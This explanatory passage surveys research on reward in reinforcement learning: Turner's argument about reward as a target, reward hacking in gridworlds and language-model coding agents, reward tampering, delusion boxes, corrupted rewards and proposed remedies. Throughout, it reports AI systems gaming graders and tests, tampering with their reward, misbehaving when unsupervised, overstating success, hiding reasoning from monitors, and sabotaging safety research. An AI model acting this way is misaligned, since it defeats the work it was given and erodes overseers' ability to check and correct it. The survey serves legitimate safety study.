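advantage × gradient of log π(answer | question)

The network receives only the state, and the next question does not contain the score of the last answer. In the two-box diagram, the reward arrow runs to the agent, so the agent here has to include the training program as well as the network.

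In ordinary use, the network still acts as a policy, but its weights usually stay fixed and nobody computes a reward. A coding agent may read that three tests have failed, or a user may write "that's wrong", but these are observations rather than rewards. Developers can put feedback into the text the model reads, and some systems feed a judge's written comments back to a model to improve its prompts.

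Reward can affect the finished model even less directly. In the last stage of DeepSeek-V4's training, called *on-policy distillation*, one model learned to match the probabilities that several specialist models assigned to text it had written. Reinforcement learning had shaped the specialists, but the loss in this stage contained no reward and measured only how far the model's probabilities were from theirs.

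### Does a trained model aim at reward?

If the network never receives its reward, it may not learn to aim at getting reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it usually does not. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If those computations did not involve the button, the update does not make the robot interested in the button. A robot that later works out what the button does could press it, but this would only train it to press buttons, and nothing it has learned so far gives it a reason to do that.

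Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, agents that seek reward, the goal or red things all score the same. This is the most convincing part of the essay, and it agrees with the earlier result that no reward can separate two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the reward-maximising policy do not refute this argument, because they typically assume that the agent tries everything, including seizing the button.

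The argument has limits, some of which Turner stated himself. It concerns algorithms such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. For example, a program that plans by predicting the reward of each possible move uses reward to choose its move. An early commenter on Turner's essay agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but was sceptical of the particular departures he described, since developers use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward.

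Turner had also not analysed training that starts from a pre-trained language model. He had assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, and so would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he withdraws that argument, because a language model's pre-training includes text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one spontaneously.

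The follow-up also addresses models that exploit their graders, such as by writing the expected test results into a program. Turner describes these models as finding an unintended solution, which is different from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence, he cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model could edit its own reward function, and did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. One reader replied that OpenAI's o3 does seem to want to "solve the task", but that it treats the task as something closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. Such a model could cause similar problems without pursuing reward for its own sake.

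Newer evidence comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded a compact style of Python code and the developer preferred ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The measure was

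grader gap = rate of compact code in copy 1 − rate of compact code in copy 2

If the copies used compact code 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. Because the grader and the developer always disagreed, a positive gap could not come from the model assuming that they wanted the same thing.

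The researchers applied this test to successive versions of o3 from a period of reinforcement learning before any safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed near zero. In two tests of honesty, the later version's behaviour also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. To check the method, the researchers used a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit its graders. Its gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

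Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise found that explicit reasoning about reward increased during this part of o3's training (*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, 2026).

These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves a language model indifferent to reward, but they do not show that o3 was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whatever the reason. A model might do this because it values approval, or because it has some other aim and expects approval to protect that aim. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes how hard it is to distinguish these motives by reading what a model writes. Almost any mention of reward set off such long reasoning about what the testers wanted that the text could support nearly any interpretation.

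Turner's point about definitions still holds. An algorithm can maximise expected reward without producing a network that aims at reward, and experiments have to determine what the network does aim at. The answer matters most in ordinary use, where there is normally no grader. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that keeps its promises only because it thinks somebody is grading its honesty may stop when it concludes that nobody is.

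## When the reward signal departs from the intended task

An agent can collect a high reward without doing what its designer wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In the standard model, this can happen in three ways. The reward function may describe the wrong task, or it may describe the right task but use false information. The agent may also change the function or its output, although under the boundary rule it should not be able to change either at will.

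### A wrong function, a false input and a changed reward

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat race with a wrong reward function. The designer wants the boat to go clockwise around a small track. The boat earns 3 whenever it moves clockwise onto a tile with an arrow, and loses 1 on every step. If four of the track's eight tiles have arrows, a lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4, which adds up to 50 over an episode of 100 steps. The boat can also earn 50 without going around the track, by moving back and forth across the edge of one arrow tile, which earns 3 − 2 = 1 every two steps. In the video game that inspired this example, an agent scored about 20% more by circling a lagoon than it would have by winning.

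Learning the reward function from people's choices can still lead to such mistakes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in a simulated tomato garden, where a program learned its reward function from 1,800 comparisons between pairs of runs. Runs that visited more tomato tiles always won, so the program learned to reward every entry into a tomato tile, although the true reward was only for the first visit, when the plant got its water. The agent therefore stayed at one plant.

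The original tomato garden of Leike and colleagues shows how false inputs can make the reward wrong even when the rule, counting watered tomatoes, is right. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, all the tomatoes look watered. Suppose there are ten, and an agent that walks around watering them keeps eight watered on average. It receives an average reward of 8 per step, while an agent under the bucket receives 10. After 50 steps under the bucket, only about 10 × 0.97⁵⁰ = 2.2 tomatoes are still watered.

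For tampering with the reward function itself, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a grid with diamonds and rocks. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. By mistake, the program starts with a reward of +1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also step on two special tiles that reverse the numbers. With one diamond and two rocks, the possible results are these:

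| What the agent does | Reward it receives per step at the end | Reward by the designer's standard |
|---|---|---|
| visits the user, then brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| avoids the user and brings in the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| makes both numbers +1 and brings in everything | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent chooses the last row. Whether this counts as tampering depends on how one describes the grid. In an ordinary MDP, the special tiles are part of the state, and nothing marks them as the place where the program stores its reward function. The designer has to add that information and the conditions under which the reward function is supposed to work.

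### An agent that can write its own observations

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an ideal agent with full control over its inputs. A *delusion box* sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. The agent writes the program that runs in the box, and this program can replace any observation, including the reward.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent believes with probability P that it has such a box, and it expects an average reward of r̄ if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent can set its reward to 1. Not using it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

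P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from doing the intended task will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it will use the box by the time it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent whose goal is to see certain observations can use it to produce them, and an agent whose goal is to predict its observations can use it to make them predictable. An agent whose goal is to gain knowledge would not use the box consistently, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. But its goal is not specifically to do the designer's task either.

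Ring and Orseau (2011) study agents that can use a "delusion box" to alter their own observations, including their reward. They then let the environment overwrite the agent's program. Once an agent uses the box to guarantee itself the maximum reward, it can lose that reward only by losing the program that operates the box. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-seeking agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. These conclusions apply to ideal agents that plan to maximise their reward signal. Turner has argued that a trained network may not be such an agent.

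### What an agent can learn from a corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, cover all three failures with one formula. Each state s has a true reward r(s), but the agent observes

r̂(s) = Cₛ(r(s))

The *corruption function* C leaves the reward unchanged in healthy states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is.

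Without further assumptions, no agent can handle this problem well. Suppose the robot has 100 steps to spend in the shower or the kitchen, and observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These rewards may be true, or the true rewards may be 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. If the robot spends all its time in the shower, it earns 100 in the first case and 0 in the second. If it divides its time equally, it earns 50 in either case. No plan guarantees more than 50, although an agent that knew the true rewards would earn 100.

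The general proof uses the same reversal. Every environment has a counterpart in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function keeps the agent's observations the same. The agent therefore acts the same way in both, and its total true rewards in the two add up to the number of steps. So the worst-case loss of any policy, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is at least half the largest loss possible.

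Limiting the number of corrupt states does not guarantee that an agent will do well. Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. They compare an agent that maximises the observed reward with one that uses it only as evidence about the true reward. In some environments, both still do almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, each agent can lose 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1. The second agent may settle in a corrupt state with a high observed reward because it can't tell which readings are false, even though it isn't trying to fool its sensor.

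It helps if an agent can get information about a state while it is in a different one. An ordinary reinforcement learner can learn the reward for being in the shower only from the faulty reading it gets there. If it can also ask a person in the kitchen about the shower, it can check that reading. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that can be corrupt. With q = 2, five reports are enough, because at least three must be right and a majority vote will give the true reward.

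Careful human evaluations in a laboratory can meet this condition. So can stories, because people can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable, since each action mainly shows how the person values the states they can reach next. But the theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the information. If a supervisor is wrong about showers, the agent will get the same wrong information wherever it is, and a majority vote won't correct it.

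Where such data are missing, an agent can do better by optimising less. A *quantiliser* picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisers on a small grid with four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With Q-learning, the average observed reward was 0.92 per step, but the average true reward was 0.01. The best quantiliser had the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77. The method needs good states to outnumber corrupt ones. With only one good tile, the best quantiliser's true reward was 0.38, and results varied greatly from run to run.

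### When one reward can stand in for another

Designers often know that their reward is only a rough version of what they want, and hope that raising one will raise the other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is guaranteed. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

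where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. In other words, some change of policy improves one return and reduces the other. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the rewards for the rooms it cleans add up.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Stand-in rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes: the attic alone scores above the other two rooms together |
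| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes: the attic and bedroom score above the kitchen alone |

Leaving out a detail is harmless here only if the omitted details matter less together than any detail the designer included.

Even the first row fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, and so scores 0.6 under both functions. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. It scores 1.5 under the true function but only 0.5 under the stand-in, so the stand-in ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, when all random policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem. But for any finite set of policies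 that behave differently, a useful stand-in exists.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the harm is tiny or no learning algorithm would ever find the bad policy. It also treats the true and stand-in rewards symmetrically, although a policy with a high true reward and a low stand-in reward is rarely dangerous. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test based on a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. The stand-in must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the stand-in leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's. If human drivers earn a true reward of 50, a trained policy that earns 30 is hacking and one that earns 60 is not, even if 100 was possible.

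### Measuring the gap with a hidden score

Leike and colleagues measure how far an agent departs from the intended task by giving each of their grids two functions. The agent receives the reward R but never sees the *performance function* R*, which scores the agent on what the researchers want. In the boat race, R* is the boat's net clockwise movement.

Another grid, Absent Supervisor, has a short path to the goal across a forbidden tile and a longer path around it. Reaching the goal adds 50 to both R and R*, and each step subtracts 1. Crossing the tile always subtracts 30 from R*, but it subtracts 30 from R only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The two scores therefore differ only when the agent crosses unsupervised. If it crosses in every unsupervised episode, the average gap across all episodes is 15.

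In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these grids into text and tested language models on them. GPT-5-mini averaged a reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4, a gap of 14.7, so it almost always crossed when unsupervised. But the prompts didn't explain the rewards or the goal, and the models tended to take the short path whether or not a supervisor was present, so the results are poor evidence that the models were trying to deceive anyone.

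The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both scores and showed no such gap. In the boat race, the two largest models learned to move back and forth on an arrow tile. Their reward rose to about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. An agent that crossed the tile in every episode could average at most 35, so this model had probably learned to cross mainly when the supervisor was absent.

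Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past actions and adding a bonus for randomness. None of these removed the problem. They blame the models' initial competence, since a model that immediately finds a decent shortcut never produces the better behaviour that training could reinforce. Stating the task helped a larger, untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, whose hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22 when it was told to complete laps. A version that reasons before acting scored 48 without that instruction.

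A high hidden score can also mislead. On a grid that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, the reasoning model scored 41, close to the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect.

### Language models that satisfy the grader

Programming tasks allow similar measurements on more realistic work. For example, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains models on competition problems using reward from an evaluator with loopholes, and uses a stricter evaluator only to audit the results. If 90% of programs passed the first evaluator and 40% passed the second, at least half of all the programs would have passed the first without solving the problem.

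Another method, ImpossibleBench, changes the tests to contradict the task, so a model can pass only by cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used such tasks to examine *character training*, which aims to give a model stable values. The researchers rewarded character-trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that allowed cheating, and found that the earlier training did not prevent reward hacking.

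Evaluators have also found cheating in the leading models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or interfered with the set-up of a task. The models rejected such strategies when asked about them, so they seemed to know that users would not want them. METR also tried adding different instructions to a prompt, with results that Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces:

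| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| none | 80% |
| use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| do not cheat | 80% |
| do not reward hack | 70% |
| take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

No instruction made much difference. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80% of the time on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

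These rates come from tests, so they don't measure how often models hack in everyday use. Rogero also cites a study by the research organisation Transluce, which rated nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it examined as severe cases of overstating success or evading review. Studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more often, though Rogero finds that the models' methods have become more sophisticated.

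Some of these failures are errors in the reward function. In 2026, OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward model for a "nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to replies about mischievous creatures. Other failures show how hard it is to know where an agent's control ends. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other targets, apparently to cheat on tests. An agent that can run commands may reach systems that its designers never considered part of the task.

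Learning to cheat on one task can also affect a model's behaviour on others. Rogero summarises a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. *Inoculation prompting* worked better. In this method, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so a model that hacks is following its instructions instead of breaking them. This is meant to stop the wider bad behaviour, but it doesn't repair the faulty reward. Researchers don't fully understand why it works, and later work has found gaps in it.

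Making tests harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, but some models respond by looking for other exploits. Developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But if they include the monitor's output in the reward, the model may learn to hide its reasoning and continue to hack.

### Judging changes by the present reward function

In their paper on tampering, Everitt and colleagues look for agents that have no reason to interfere with their reward. They draw the possible effects of an action as arrows in a diagram. If no path leads from the action through the reward function to the reward the agent is maximising, the agent has nothing to gain by changing the function. If there is such a path, the agent might gain from changing the function, but it won't necessarily.

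One way to remove the path is to have the agent score imagined futures with its current reward function. At the start of the diamond example, that function gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. Bringing in everything is therefore worth only 1, however the agent later changes the rewards, while bringing in just the two rocks is worth 2, so the agent has no reason to step on the special tiles.

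But this agent does have a reason to avoid the user, because a correction would make it stop collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider another agent, which plans as if its current reward function would control all its future actions. That agent neither seeks nor avoids corrections, so in their example it passes the user, is corrected, and ends up collecting diamonds.

Making an agent indifferent to changes in its reward function works only if the function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, the agent might gain by changing it to appear cooperative. An indifferent agent also won't protect a good reward function from accidents, and it will keep following a bad one if nobody corrects it.

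### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) addresses mistakes in the function itself. The agent does not take the designer's stated reward literally, but uses it to infer what the designer probably wanted:

Pr(true reward | stated reward) ∝ Pr(stated reward | true reward) × Pr(true reward)

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot in a building without ice, and the robot later has to work in an icy yard. The stated reward has no penalty for ice. Crossing ice is either harmless or does damage worth 10, and the robot initially assigns each possibility a probability of one half. The designer would have written the same reward in both cases because ice never came up, so the stated reward doesn't change these probabilities. The expected damage from crossing the ice is 5, and the robot should take any detour that reduces its reward by less than that.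 If it plans for the worst case, it should accept a detour that reduces its reward by up to 10.

The main objection concerns the first factor on the right-hand side. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. This assumption fits the icy yard, where the mistake appears only after training. In the boat race, the loophole is already present during training, so the method could treat the boat's back-and-forth movement as evidence of what the designer wanted. The agent never observes a true reward, so it can't learn from experience how stated rewards relate to true ones. Somebody has to specify that relation, and may get it wrong.

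### Computing reward from the agent's model of the world

Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal for dealing with false inputs, which is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what it currently sees. In the tomato garden, an agent with a good model would predict that the plants keep drying out while it wears the bucket. After 50 steps, the reward would be about 2.2, the expected number of watered tomatoes, instead of 10, so the agent would do better to take the bucket off and water the plants.

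The reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is difficult. If the agent stores its beliefs in a neural network, further training can change what the stored numbers mean. For example, an update might change the meaning of the pair (0.9, 0.1) from "the tomato is probably watered" to "the tomato is probably dry". A reward function that still used the old meaning would then reward the agent for dry tomatoes. An agent that foresaw such changes might also resist improvements to its model.

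The model must also contain the facts that matter for reward. As in the lever task, a model trained to predict observations may leave them out. Tracking the hidden tomatoes improves its predictions only if the agent may see them again.

### Approving actions in advance

A supervisor can also set the reward before the agent acts. The agent proposes an action, the supervisor scores it, and the agent receives that score whatever happens next. If the supervisor gives 0 for putting on the bucket and 1 for watering a dry plant, an agent that puts on the bucket gets 0, not 10, even if it then sees ten healthy-looking tomatoes. Everitt and colleagues list feedback on hypothetical situations, of which this is one form, among the ways to teach an agent the right reward function.

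The supervisor, however, has to predict the results. Suppose the agent proposes a new watering system that would save eight plants, but the supervisor expects it to save two. The supervisor expects another plan to save nine, but it would flood the garden. If each plan's score is the number of plants the supervisor expects it to save, the agent gets 2 for the good plan and 9 for the bad one, so it learns to propose plans that look good to the supervisor. The actual results can make later scores more accurate only if the supervisor learns from them.

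This problem grows as agents take on work that people find hard to check. Rogero cites a 2026 report by the developers of the Qwen models, which found that reward hacking becomes more common as coding agents outgrow the systems that verify their work. Requiring advance approval doesn't stop an agent from misleading the supervisor before it asks for that approval. To prevent this, the supervisor needs information about the proposal from a source the agent doesn't control.
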